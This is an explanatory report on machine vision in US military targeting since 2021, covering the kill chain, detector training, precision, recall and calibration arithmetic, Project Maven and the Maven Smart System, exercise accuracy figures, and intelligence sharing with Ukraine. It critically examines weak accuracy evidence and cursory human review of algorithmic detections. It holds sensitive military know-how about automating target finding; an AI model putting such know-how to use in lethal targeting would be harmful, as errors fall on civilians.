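# Machine vision in military targeting since 2021: where it has been used, how it is tested and who oversees it

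## What machine vision does in the targeting cycle

Machine vision, or computer vision, is software that finds, labels or follows objects in images and video. Armed forces run it on pictures from drones, satellites and radar to mark things that may be military targets, such as trucks, missile launchers, ships and people. The US Air Force said it first used such software in a live targeting process in 2021. Armed forces have since used machine vision in fighting in Ukraine, Iraq, Syria, Yemen, Gaza and Iran. The best-known American effort is Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that began in 2017.

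Most of this software marks images rather than firing weapons. People, and increasingly other software, then use those marks in a series of steps that may end in a strike. The harm a wrong mark can do depends largely on what happens in those later steps, so this section describes them first.

### The steps from finding to striking

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners have time to write into a plan or into the orders that schedule air missions. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up too late for that. A launcher can fall into either category, whether it is parked or moving.

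*Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) divides the fast version of targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers often call this sequence the kill chain, and "targeting cycle" is a milder name for it.

Suppose a drone is filming a road. At the find step, the people or software watching notice something, and staff judge whether it meets enough criteria to deserve a closer look. They may pursue it at once, pass it to the planners who handle deliberate targeting, keep watching, drop it, or add it to the no-strike list of things forces must not attack. At the fix step, sensors focus on the object. This step must produce a positive identification, a location precise enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the object will stay within reach. If the drone loses the object behind a row of buildings during the track step, the crew will probably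 have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.

In the fourth step, called "target", operations staff validate the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and any special restrictions. They estimate the damage to people and property nearby, pick a weapon, and get a decision from someone authorized to make it. If a strike might kill or injure civilians, the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow a formula or casualty estimate alone to determine whether it goes ahead. At the engage step, the order goes out, and the people carrying it out keep checking the target's identity until the weapon lands. The assess step is a first look at the result, and a confirmed miss may lead to a second strike.

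Commanders set objectives, and analysts build files on possible targets months or years in advance. This work includes target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. Validation is a separate check of whether the target fits the commander's guidance and the law. A target can pass validation based on an outdated file.

Machine vision is used mostly at the find step. It can also propose an identity for an object at the fix step, follow the object at the track step, and help analysts review images of the damage at the assess step. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe these four steps as the ones that depend most on surveillance, while target and engage depend on labour, forces and decisions. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, likewise placed the gain in speed at find and fix, before anyone authorises a strike. Detecting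 a truck in an image does not establish who lives in the house beside it or whether hitting the truck would be lawful.

Later steps rely on the software's label. If the software labels a water tanker as a launcher and nobody corrects it, the legal check and the choice of weapon will both be based on a launcher. The doctrine also allows a shorter process when the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it. Find and fix may then happen almost together, and the coordination and approval that follow may be much shorter, which leaves less time to notice the error.

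### From labelled images to boxes on a screen

To build a detector, people first draw a box around each object of interest in a large number of images and label it. By December 2017, Maven's labellers had marked about 150,000 images by hand and expected to reach a million within weeks.

To train the model, a program feeds it an image, compares its boxes and labels with the human ones, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. The program repeats this many times across the whole collection. Engineers keep some labelled images out of training and use them afterwards to test the model. A detection commonly counts as correct if its label matches the human label and the area the two boxes share is at least half of the total area they cover together.

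In use, the model takes in a new image, with no human-drawn boxes for comparison, and produces a list of detections. Each has a marked area, a label such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many of the scores are low, and showing every box would clutter the image, so the operators or engineers set a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, a truck with a score of 0.83 appears on the analyst's screen, while a truck with a score of 0.75 does not, and nothing on the screen indicates that the model detected it.

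When a model labels an object a truck with a score of 0.83, the chance that the object is a truck may be 83%, or it may be 60%. The only way to find out is to collect many detections with scores around 0.83 and count how many were right. The result may also change with the place and the season, because the images a model processes in use can differ from those it was trained on, a difference engineers call distribution shift.

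*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps adopted Maven's tools. Soldiers told researchers that an algorithm's performance had dropped when the weather changed. They worked with the developers to improve it. At other times operators noticed accuracy falling and switched algorithms off. Probasco treats this as healthy scepticism, which seems right, though it works only where somebody can tell that accuracy has fallen. The organisers of a training exercise can tell because they know where the practice targets are, but in a war that knowledge is often missing.

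A basic detector treats each frame of a video as a new image. If it detects a truck in 90% of frames, then at 30 frames a second the box around the truck will disappear in about three frames every second. Tracking software fills these gaps. It uses the truck's speed and direction to predict where the truck should be in the next frame, matches that prediction to the nearest detection, and keeps the box on the screen through a few missed frames. During those frames, the box marks only a predicted position. If two similar trucks cross, the tracker can swap them, so that the analyst follows the wrong one with no visible break. Manson recounted in Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that on small sea drones, spray on the lens could also interrupt an algorithm that was following a ship.

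### Precision, recall and rare targets

Two basic measures of a detector are precision and recall. Precision is the share of the things it marked that were correctly labeled, and recall is the share of the real objects in the scene that it marked.

- Precision = true detections ÷ all detections
- Recall = true detections ÷ all real objects of that kind

An invented example shows how far recall and precision can differ. An area contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. The detector has a recall of 90%, so it marks 45 of the launchers and misses 5. Its false alarm rate is 1%, so it also wrongly marks about 100 of the 9,950 other vehicles as launchers. The analyst's screen shows about 145 vehicles marked as launchers, of which 45 are real, giving a precision of about 31%.

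A claim that a system is "99% accurate" is nearly worthless when the target is rare. The detector in this example is working properly, with a 1% false alarm rate, and is right about almost 99% of the vehicles. But a detector that never marked anything would be right about 99.5% of them, because 9,950 of the 10,000 are not launchers.

The general formula makes the cause plain. Let *p* be the share of vehicles that are launchers, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate. Then:

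precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, false alarms from the huge number of ordinary vehicles far outnumber the true detections. At a military depot with 1,000 vehicles, half of them launchers, the same detector would mark 450 launchers correctly and about 5 other vehicles wrongly, which is a precision of 99%. A precision figure from a test on a tank park therefore gives very little idea of how the software will perform over a city.

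Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more launchers. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false alarm rate on the original 10,000 vehicles to 0.1% and recall to 70%. The screen then shows 35 real launchers and about 10 false ones, for a precision of 78%, but 15 launchers are missed instead of 5. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does, since a missed launcher may fire on somebody and a false one may be a farmer's lorry.

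Setting the threshold is therefore a judgement about risk, even if an engineer does it. Manson found that officers do think about error this way. She told Hendrix that they expected to accept more risk from algorithms at sea, where a missed shot hits water, than in a city, where it hits civilians. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that civilian boats have already left.

### Project Maven before 2021

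The American military turned to machine vision because it had more video than people to watch it. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a conversation between Bateman and Manson, Manson recalled a case in which five people spent all day watching drone feeds and still missed a lot. Satellite imagery makes the problem worse. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

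Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer then working at the Pentagon, proposed letting software do the first pass. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, asked for a demonstration. A colleague of Cukor's paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book on Project Maven. Work approved the project in April 2017.

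The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described Maven that December as a crash programme to get deep learning, the technique behind modern detectors, into a combat theatre within six months of funding. Defense programmes usually take years to deliver anything.

Project Maven's stated aim was to sort through drone footage, and officials at the time said it had nothing to do with targeting. But Cukor and his backers intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects, according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book. Her account rests on long interviews with Cukor, who had little reason to invent it. It is also supported by the fact that he wanted a white dot that a user could click to get a coordinate.

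The first algorithms went to American special operations forces in Somalia and performed badly. The software assessed each frame separately, so the marks flickered on and off, as the arithmetic above would predict. It also marked nearly everything. The operators found it distracting and disconnected it. Maven then sent someone who understood the work of watching drone video. This person became, in effect, an unpaid extra analyst on the team while coaxing the others to try the software again. Together they worked on small but important details of the display, such as whether to mark a person with an open box or a solid blob. A blob might hide something carried on the person's shoulder, such as a weapon.

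The turning point came during a live raid, when an algorithm marked someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had spotted. This evidently persuaded some doubters. But one correct detection is only some evidence of the software's recall and none of its precision, and Kraus notes that more than half of Maven's detections at that stage were wrong. Even so, by the end of 2018 the software had reached over 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan.

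Cukor defended sending out minimally tested systems by arguing that only real use would improve them and teach soldiers when to trust them. The argument has some merit, since no test set in California would have contained those bushes. But the people harmed by an early mistake are those under the drone, who had no say in the decision to use the systems.

Google was an early supplier. Cukor hoped that its cloud division would provide the detection algorithms and the interface soldiers would use to work with them, a sort of Google Earth for war. After employees discovered the company's part in the project and protested in 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but dropped that commitment less than seven years later.

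After Google decided to withdraw from Maven, its algorithms continued to support the project's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, according to Kraus. The Maven team kept using the algorithms after that, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work.

Google's exit did change the display. Cukor asked Palantir, a data analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan, to build it. Palantir was reluctant at first because it also wanted to do the analysis. It developed a prototype in competition with others, including Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, and largely won. In 2020 the 18th Airborne Corps began testing whether the result could support targeting directly. Maven also started training models on satellite images that year, partly because satellites are harder to shoot down or jam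 than drones.

### The Maven Smart System on the screen

That prototype became the Maven Smart System, and people often use "Maven" for both the system and the programme. They are different things. Project Maven is the Pentagon programme, which develops detection models among much else. The Maven Smart System is the Palantir-built platform that displays those detections beside other data and carries a target from nomination to strike. The platform can take in detections from other suppliers' models too. An error in a Maven detection may therefore come from the model, from the data around it, or from the way the platform presents it, and different organisations are responsible for each. (Control of the programme and the platform has also moved around inside the Pentagon.)

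The platform shows users a map. CSIS reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 data sources in 2024, and that the number has grown since. Sources useful for targeting include drone video, ground radar, intercepted signals, documents, and synthetic aperture radar, which can produce images through cloud and in darkness. Detection models run on the imagery and mark possible targets with yellow boxes.

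The user can then confirm or reject the label. After choosing a target, the user gets a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user picks one, orders the strike and watches the effects through the same sensor feeds without leaving the platform.

In the version that the 18th Airborne Corps developed, Probasco describes several people sharing the work that one person appears to do in those demonstrations. Intelligence analysts review the highlighted images, a request goes up the chain of command for approval, and the decision passes to a firing unit. Analysts then examine the damage and store their assessment in the system. The platform can also limit each person's access by role and security clearance.

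Much of the gain comes from combining separate systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work had needed eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Cukor said that before such tools, his people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Machine vision accounts for only part of this gain, because a shared map without detection models would also have saved people much of the copying.

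Supporters most often quote a figure from the Corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, where, according to Probasco, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. That is a striking difference even if the counting was generous. The exercises ended with live rounds against practice targets, however, and the comparison covers efficiency, with no count of wrong targets on either side. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but the evidence it offers is about speed, staffing and convenience, not rigour.

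The same goes for the numbers Manson got from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles much of Maven's image work. The official said that machine vision raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under a hundred to a thousand, and that language models raised it to five thousand.

A language model is a general model that developers train mostly on text, such as Claude or ChatGPT. It answers questions and summarises material.

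Language models in the Maven Smart System let users ask questions in ordinary English and can search thousands of detections for patterns over time. They speed up work on detections that a vision model has already made but, as Manson explained in her conversation with Bateman, they do not find targets in the imagery.

### Six decision points

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026). He added that AI could turn work that had taken hours or days into seconds. Both statements can be true, but the final decision is one step in a long process, and the other steps influence which choices the decision-maker has.

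Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024 gives the most specific account of what has changed. The people building the Maven Smart System described a decision loop that involved a person at six points and could end in lethal action. With the system's help, computers were replacing people at three of the six, and the person's role at one point in the loop was becoming supervisory. Manson did not name the six points when she gave this account to Hendrix, and her wording leaves open whether the supervised point is one of the three. A person would therefore remain fully in charge at either two or three points, including the decision to strike. Manson did not match the six points to the six steps of the targeting cycle, and the numbers may agree by chance, so her account does not show that machines now do the finding, fixing and tracking.

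Manson pointed out that Pentagon policy calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force but does not guarantee a human in the loop. In her view, this suggests something closer to supervision.

Human supervision can be cursory. In a passage of Manson's book that Kraus quotes, one officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps while it supported Ukraine, told Manson that all of this would eventually be automated.

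Reviewing boxes quickly makes sense when most of them are right, but not when targets are rare. If the target is a column of tanks on an empty road, a long pause over each box gains nothing and may let the column escape. In the launcher example, with its 145 boxes, a reviewer who rejects nine in ten of the false boxes and keeps all the true ones passes on 45 launchers and about 10 other vehicles, so about 82% of what reaches the next step is correct. A reviewer who accepts everything passes on all 145, of which 31% are correct. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, so to tell them apart an outsider would need to know how long people spend on each decision and how many separate sources they use to check each target. Manson argues that the military would have to disclose both.

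## First US operational use and measured accuracy, 2020 to 2024

### The Air Force's announcement

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, announced the service's first live use of machine vision in a speech near Washington on 20 September 2021. He said the Air Force had that year "deployed AI algorithms for the first time to a live operational kill chain". The algorithms were meant for automated target recognition, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI Algorithms Deployed in Kill Chain Target Recognition*. The work involved an air operations centre, which directs air missions, and the Distributed Common Ground System, a network of sites where analysts process intelligence from drones and other aircraft.

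Kendall called this a step from experiment to real military capability. The aim was to reduce the manual work of identifying targets and speed up decisions. He gave no details of the mission, and most of the speech was about other subjects.

An Air Force spokesperson, Jacob Bailey, later said by email that the algorithms were part of the process that produces intelligence in real time, and that they helped intelligence staff deliver it sooner. He said any site in the network could use them and support any air operations centre. His description is milder than "kill chain" but compatible with it, because the chain includes finding and fixing a target.

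Neither Kendall nor Bailey named the country, the target or the sensor. They also did not say whether a strike followed, who checked the software's output or how often it was wrong. The event could have been anything from an attack on a person to routine surveillance of an airfield.

Kendall probably meant "first" for the Air Force's own intelligence network, not for American forces as a whole. Maven's algorithms had reached American special operations forces in Somalia in 2017. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, places Maven in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the head of Islamic State, and in the 2020 drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Suleimani.

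Three weeks before the speech, an American drone strike in Kabul had killed ten civilians. According to Kraus, Maven played no part in it. One member of the Maven team later argued that the ten would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. An anecdote offers some support for this view. Just before another strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the picture, and when the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in under a second. But the team already knew that the analyst had been slow with that clip. A clip from Afghanistan in 2018, when the software marked trees as people and rocks as buildings, would support the opposite conclusion.

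### A test with 25% accuracy and 90% confidence

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. He did not connect it with the algorithms Kendall had announced. The recogniser had worked well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the testers gave it data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was correct about 25% of the time, as *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported.

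This is a clear case of distribution shift. During training, a model learns whatever patterns separate the labelled objects from everything else in its images. A missile on a launcher has a profile and perhaps visible wheels when seen from the side, but from above it may be little more than a narrow strip. If nearly all the training images come from one angle, the model can rely on patterns that exist only at that angle.

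The usual test on held-back images does not detect this, because those images normally come from the same collection as the training images and share their angle, season and sensor. The test estimates the error rate for images of that kind. The estimate's accuracy for other images depends on how similar they are to the test images, which may be unknown until the software is in use.

Simpson's test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it cannot show which of them lowered the accuracy. He also did not explain whether "accurate" meant precision, recall or something else, but a fall to 25% is too large to be due only to the choice of measure.

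Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, uses the term "brittle AI" for algorithms that cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Developers of self-driving cars address this by collecting more pictures, but an air force cannot film Chinese or Russian missiles from every side as easily as those developers can film pedestrians. Developers increasingly use synthetic images, which software generates from real ones. These help only if they resemble what the sensor will record, because training a model on unrealistic images of missiles introduces a different distribution shift.

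Simpson worried less about the program's low accuracy than about its confidence, which was 90%. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. That diagnosis is reasonable, but it does not help an analyst who cannot know that the data were wrong.

### Calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. In symbols, for every score *s*:

P(correct | score = *s*) = *s*

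Suppose the program in Simpson's test produces 100 detections, each with a score of 0.9. An analyst who takes each score to mean a 90% chance of being correct would expect 10 errors, but at 25% accuracy there would be 75.

Engineers often summarise such gaps in one number, the expected calibration error. They sort the detections into groups by score and compare each group's average score with the share that was correct. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

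calibration error = Σ (*n*ₖ ÷ *N*) × |share correctₖ − average scoreₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of detections in group *k* and *N* is the total. The error is 0 when calibration is perfect. If all 100 of these detections are in one group, it is |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65.

A model can give unfamiliar images scores this high because training raises its scores for correct answers on the labelled images, and ordinary training does not penalize high scores on images unlike them. Most detectors also have no separate output that flags unfamiliar images, unless engineers add one.

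A system's accuracy score affects how much checking people do. Suppose an analyst takes one minute to check a detection, and colleagues take eight minutes to correct a wrong one that gets passed on. If 90% of detections are correct, skipping the check adds an average of 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 minutes of correction, which is less than the minute saved. If only 25% are correct, it adds 0.75 × 8 = 6 minutes, so checking is faster overall. When a mistake may kill somebody, the check is worth making in both cases, but a long queue of detections still pushes people towards trusting the score.

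Raising the confidence threshold may not help. It helps only when false detections tend to score lower than true ones. If both cluster around 0.9, a higher threshold removes true detections along with false ones.

Calibration can fail even when every object looks just as it did in training. Take the depot from the earlier example, where half of the vehicles are launchers, and suppose that engineers calibrated the detector there. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a vehicle is a launcher. In the wider area, only 50 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, so the odds before anyone looks at an image are 1 to 199 instead of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule scales the detector's odds by the same factor:

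odds in the wider area = 9 × (1 ÷ 199) ≈ 0.045

That is a probability of about 4%, but the screen still shows a score of 0.9 for the vehicle. Engineers can correct the score if they know how rare launchers are in the new area, but in a war they often have to guess. They can also refit the scores to newly labelled images, which works until conditions change again.

### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

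The 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises named Scarlet Dragon. In the first, held with Marines at the corps's base in North Carolina in December 2020, an algorithm analyzing commercial satellite imagery identified an inflatable tank standing in the open. The system passed the target to a Marine missile unit, which hit it.

Passing the target took 743 minutes, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. In August 2024, Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commanding general, said the time was under one minute.

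This is a big improvement in moving data between units, but it does not measure how well the software recognises targets. A tank in the open is among the easiest targets to recognise, and the organisers knew it was there. The tank was also inflatable. Armies use inflatable tanks as decoys, so software that labels one "tank" passes the exercise, but in a war the same mistake may waste a missile.

The exercises ran roughly every three months, and the corps built its development cycle around them. The Army set goals for each 90-day round instead of fixing detailed requirements years ahead. Probasco found that the Army sometimes gave several vision companies the same task to compare their approaches. A separate contractor, MORSE Corporation, tested the results continuously, and company engineers worked beside the soldiers to see what annoyed them. A 90-day cycle is very quick for the Pentagon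 but slow for problems that appear overnight, such as fresh snow.

MeriTalk (2024) reported Cogbill as saying that the corps had a baseline from 2020 and measured its algorithms against a new baseline every 90 days. If so, the corps had almost four years of results showing how its algorithms had changed. The results MeriTalk and Army Times reported from his speech were the times of 743 minutes and one minute. A series of precision and recall figures from the same exercises would be far more useful for judging the software.

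The claim that about 20 people matched a 2003 cell of more than 2,000 also comes from these exercises. Army Times and CSIS both repeat it, but both took it from Probasco. Probasco's team interviewed people who had built and used the system, and watched a development exercise in June 2023. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps when the work began, judged the developers by how efficient targeting became, so naturally efficiency is what they had to show. The 2003 cell worked during an actual invasion, against an enemy that hid and moved its forces, and an exercise reproduces only some of those conditions.

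### One thousand decisions an hour

Army leaders hoped the system would eventually let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. Probasco presents this as a vision for the future, and Army Times calls it the "ultimate goal", though readers could easily mistake it for a result, especially in a headline.

The closest figure to a demonstrated rate is much lower. In Manson's 2024 reporting for Bloomberg, a senior targeting officer estimated that it was possible to decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. The estimate concerns work that was actually being done, but it did not come from a timed trial.

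A single commander would have two minutes per decision at 30 targets an hour, 45 seconds at 80 and 3.6 seconds at 1,000. Twenty people sharing the work at 1,000 an hour would have 72 seconds per decision, though a targeting cell also needs some of those people to choose weapons and assess damage. Dismissed targets count towards the total, so a team could get much of the way to 1,000 by clearing false detections, which a bad detector would produce in large numbers.

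### What the accuracy figures measured

In October 2021 Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI targeting, said that in a recent test the software alone had a precision of 44% and people alone about 85%, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. When the software showed people where to look, their precision rose above 95%, and the work took about an hour instead of more than 320 minutes.

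The combined result is the best published evidence for the system, and it is arithmetically plausible. If the software marks 100 objects at 44% precision, 44 are real and 56 are false. Reviewers who keep all the real ones must reject at least 54 of the 56 false ones to get above 95%. This is demanding, but trained analysts could do it with clear images and enough time. The 44% precision may not be a fault, since a low threshold makes sense for software when people will check every object it marks.

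Recall, the share of real targets that the software finds, is harder to judge. O'Callaghan explained that an analyst no longer had to look at 700 square kilometres of imagery, because the software presented the places worth checking. This saved the four hours, but it also means that analysts may never look at a target the software has missed. He described the combined result as "our capabilities to identify what to look for", which leaves it unclear whether the 95% counts missed targets.

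Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time in various kinds of imagery, while Maven did so about 60% of the time. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives the same percentages for "objects" in general.

The 44% figure from 2021 and the later 60% figure may measure different things, so they don't show that the software improved. The earlier figure was described as precision, while "correctly identified a tank" sounds more like recall, or like the share of tanks labelled correctly once somebody had pointed to them. A detector can have 44% precision and 60% recall at the same time. The published figures also don't include the number of images, the threshold or the false alarm rate.

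If 84% and 60% are recall, the share of tanks found depends heavily on how the person and the software divide the work. If both search all the imagery and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.16 × 0.40 = 6.4% of the tanks and find about 94%. That figure is optimistic because their misses will not really be independent, since a tank under a net is hard for both to find. If the person checks only what the software has marked, which saves the most time, the pair cannot find more than 60%.

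Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The corps's figures of 84% and 85% partly provide one, but only for one unit and a narrow task. Manson also reported the team's objection that comparing the software with people was unfair, because software can search areas too large for any person. The objection has some merit, but it applies more to speed than to accuracy, because searching a larger area also produces more false alarms.

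The human labels used to test the software can also be wrong. Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services to label its images, and their work was inconsistent. Some became so fed up that they wrote expletives on the images. The project then tried a series of companies, with mixed results, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a labelling contract worth about $700 million. Bad labels harm the model in training and then distort its test scores, because the test penalizes the software for disagreeing with a mistaken label and credits it for repeating the mistake.

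### Moving the models

The 2024 accuracy figure for Maven fell to 30% or lower in bad conditions. Retellings of Bloomberg's article disagree on whether those conditions were snow or desert, but snow fits the other evidence much better. Much of the early training video came from the Middle East, so desert should have been easier for the models. Manson, who wrote the article, later described models trained in the desert that could not recognise objects in snow.

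Accuracy had also fallen in places without snow. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, according to *Point, click, destroy*. In The Wire China, Manson put the Philippine figure at 30% or lower and said the objects themselves were also different, so the background may not have been the only cause.

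In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30% and began to recover after the suppliers retrained the algorithms on new satellite images. Retraining took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine. This count is more useful than the 44% or 60% figure because it gives an idea of the workload. At that rate, the 700 square kilometres in O'Callaghan's example would contain 7,000 false detections, and an officer deciding on 80 an hour would need more than 87 hours to clear them. The two numbers come from different years and probably from different software, so this calculation does not describe a real shift.

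The published figures cover several different measures:

| Setting | Software | People | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early use in Somalia | Under 50% | Not given | Share of detections that were right | Kraus |
| Army test described in October 2021 | 44% | About 85% | Precision; over 95% for both together, on an unclear measure | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 18th Airborne Corps, published in 2024 | About 60% | 84% | Correct identification | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
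| Afghanistan | 70% | Not given | "Success rate" | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | Not given | "Accuracy" | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10% to 30% | Not given | "Detection scores" | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, long after deployment | 10 per square kilometre | Not given | Incorrect detections | *Point, click, destroy* |

Simpson's 25% does not belong in the table, because he did not describe the program as part of Maven.

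CSIS wrote in June 2026 that performance had by all accounts improved dramatically since the Scarlet Dragon assessment, but it gave no accuracy figure. The military began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and its developers have since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Even so, Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that on ships, "accuracy is not where anyone would want it to be".

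Use of the system has spread regardless. By September 2026 every American combatant command was using it to analyse intelligence and operations data, and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). This is decent evidence that people find the platform useful, but weak evidence that its detectors are accurate, since a shared map could be popular even if the detections on it were often wrong. Kraus notes that Maven has for years been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests, so outsiders mostly have the figures that officers chose to mention or that Manson's sources gave her.

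## Ukraine: US detections for Ukrainian forces and vision on attack drones

Machine vision has had two quite different uses in the war in Ukraine. From 2022, American staff in Germany used Maven to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukrainian forces, who could catch mistakes before deciding whether to fire. The other use is on attack drones, where a much smaller vision model runs on a chip in the drone and steers it into a target after jamming has cut the radio link. With the link down, nobody can catch a mistake the software makes in the last seconds of the dive.

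### Points of interest

In February 2022 Lloyd Austin, then the US defense secretary, sent more than 300 people from the 18th Airborne Corps headquarters to Wiesbaden, Germany. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College study of intelligence sharing with Ukraine, describes how American, allied and Ukrainian officers worked in Wiesbaden in a group code-named Task Force Dragon.

Each morning, American and Ukrainian officers agreed on which Russian units, equipment or infrastructure to look for. American and allied intelligence officers then searched satellite images, radio emissions and intercepted communications. The task force gave the Ukrainians coordinates to shoot at, according to Deccan Herald's *Key takeaways from United States' secret military partnership with Ukraine*, a summary of New York Times reporting.

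Officials avoided the word "target" because it suggested that the United States had joined the war. They called an aircraft a "track of interest" and a location on the ground a "point of interest", although its coordinates could still be used to aim a rocket launcher.

Accounts differ on how exact the locations were. The Australian Financial Review's *Eric Schmidt is helping build Ukraine's war machine* (2024), an extract from the book *New Cold Wars*, reports that the Americans pointed the Ukrainians in the right direction but did not give them precise targeting data. Kraus describes packages that often included an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. The two accounts may describe the same practice, because the Ukrainians could use drones to find the exact spot once they knew roughly where to look. American officials also had good reason in 2024 to play down how much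 they were giving.

The Pentagon stressed that battlefield decisions were Ukraine's, and the Ukrainians did decide whether to fire, but American policy shaped which targets they could choose from. According to Jones, the United States at first withheld data that would help Ukraine retake the Donbas and Crimea, then relaxed that rule in April 2022. It still refused to help with targets on Russian territory or to share the locations of Russia's most senior leaders.

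The sinking of the cruiser *Moskva* that April shows how little control the arrangement gave the Americans at that stage. On a routine call, US naval officers identified a ship in the Black Sea as the *Moskva*, the flagship of the Russian fleet there. The Ukrainians thanked them, said nothing of their plans and sank it. American officials were angry. (The identification came up in conversation and need not have involved Maven at all.)

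The division of labour became less clear once the United States supplied HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher for guided rockets. The task force reviewed Ukrainian target lists, advised on where to put the launchers and suggested when to fire. *Point, click, destroy* quotes Manson as writing that the Americans sometimes seemed to be "all but punching co-ordinates into the weapons systems themselves". According to David, another reviewer of her book, the rockets that Maven helped to aim hit ammunition stores, fuel depots and command posts far behind the front.

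To protect American sources, the task force sent only coordinates and a priority level. A Ukrainian officer who received a point of interest therefore had no image and no confidence score. Target vetting had to happen in Wiesbaden unless the Ukrainians sent a drone to look. They often had drones to send, which probably made the arrangement safer than it sounds.

With Maven's help, the corps shared 70 points of interest on some days and 267 on its busiest day. These counts do not show how many of the locations the Ukrainians struck or how many turned out to be wrong, and they reflect more than machine vision alone.

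In early March 2022, intelligence reached Ukraine between 30 minutes and an hour after American agencies received it. Manson told Bateman that the Ukrainians later sometimes acted within seconds of the Americans finding something. That must describe the best cases, when a weapon was already waiting.

Ukraine also received a version of Maven designed to work without the most sensitive American intelligence or systems. The Ukrainians built their own similar system from commercial satellite images, social media posts and the phone signals of careless Russian soldiers. Field commanders said that the live picture hoped for on phones and tablets in the trenches had not arrived by 2024.

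Maven also impressed the Ukrainians in ways that had little to do with recognising objects. Early in the war, an American official met a Ukrainian general at the Polish border with Maven running on a tablet in his car. The general was certain his forces had retaken a city. The American suggested he ring a field commander, who confirmed that they had not.

### Snow, wrecks and decoys

The vision models were poor when the war began. Manson told Bateman that nobody had adapted them to Ukraine, snow or tanks, all of which mattered when Russia launched an armoured invasion in February. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that dense foliage and decoys also hinder Maven.

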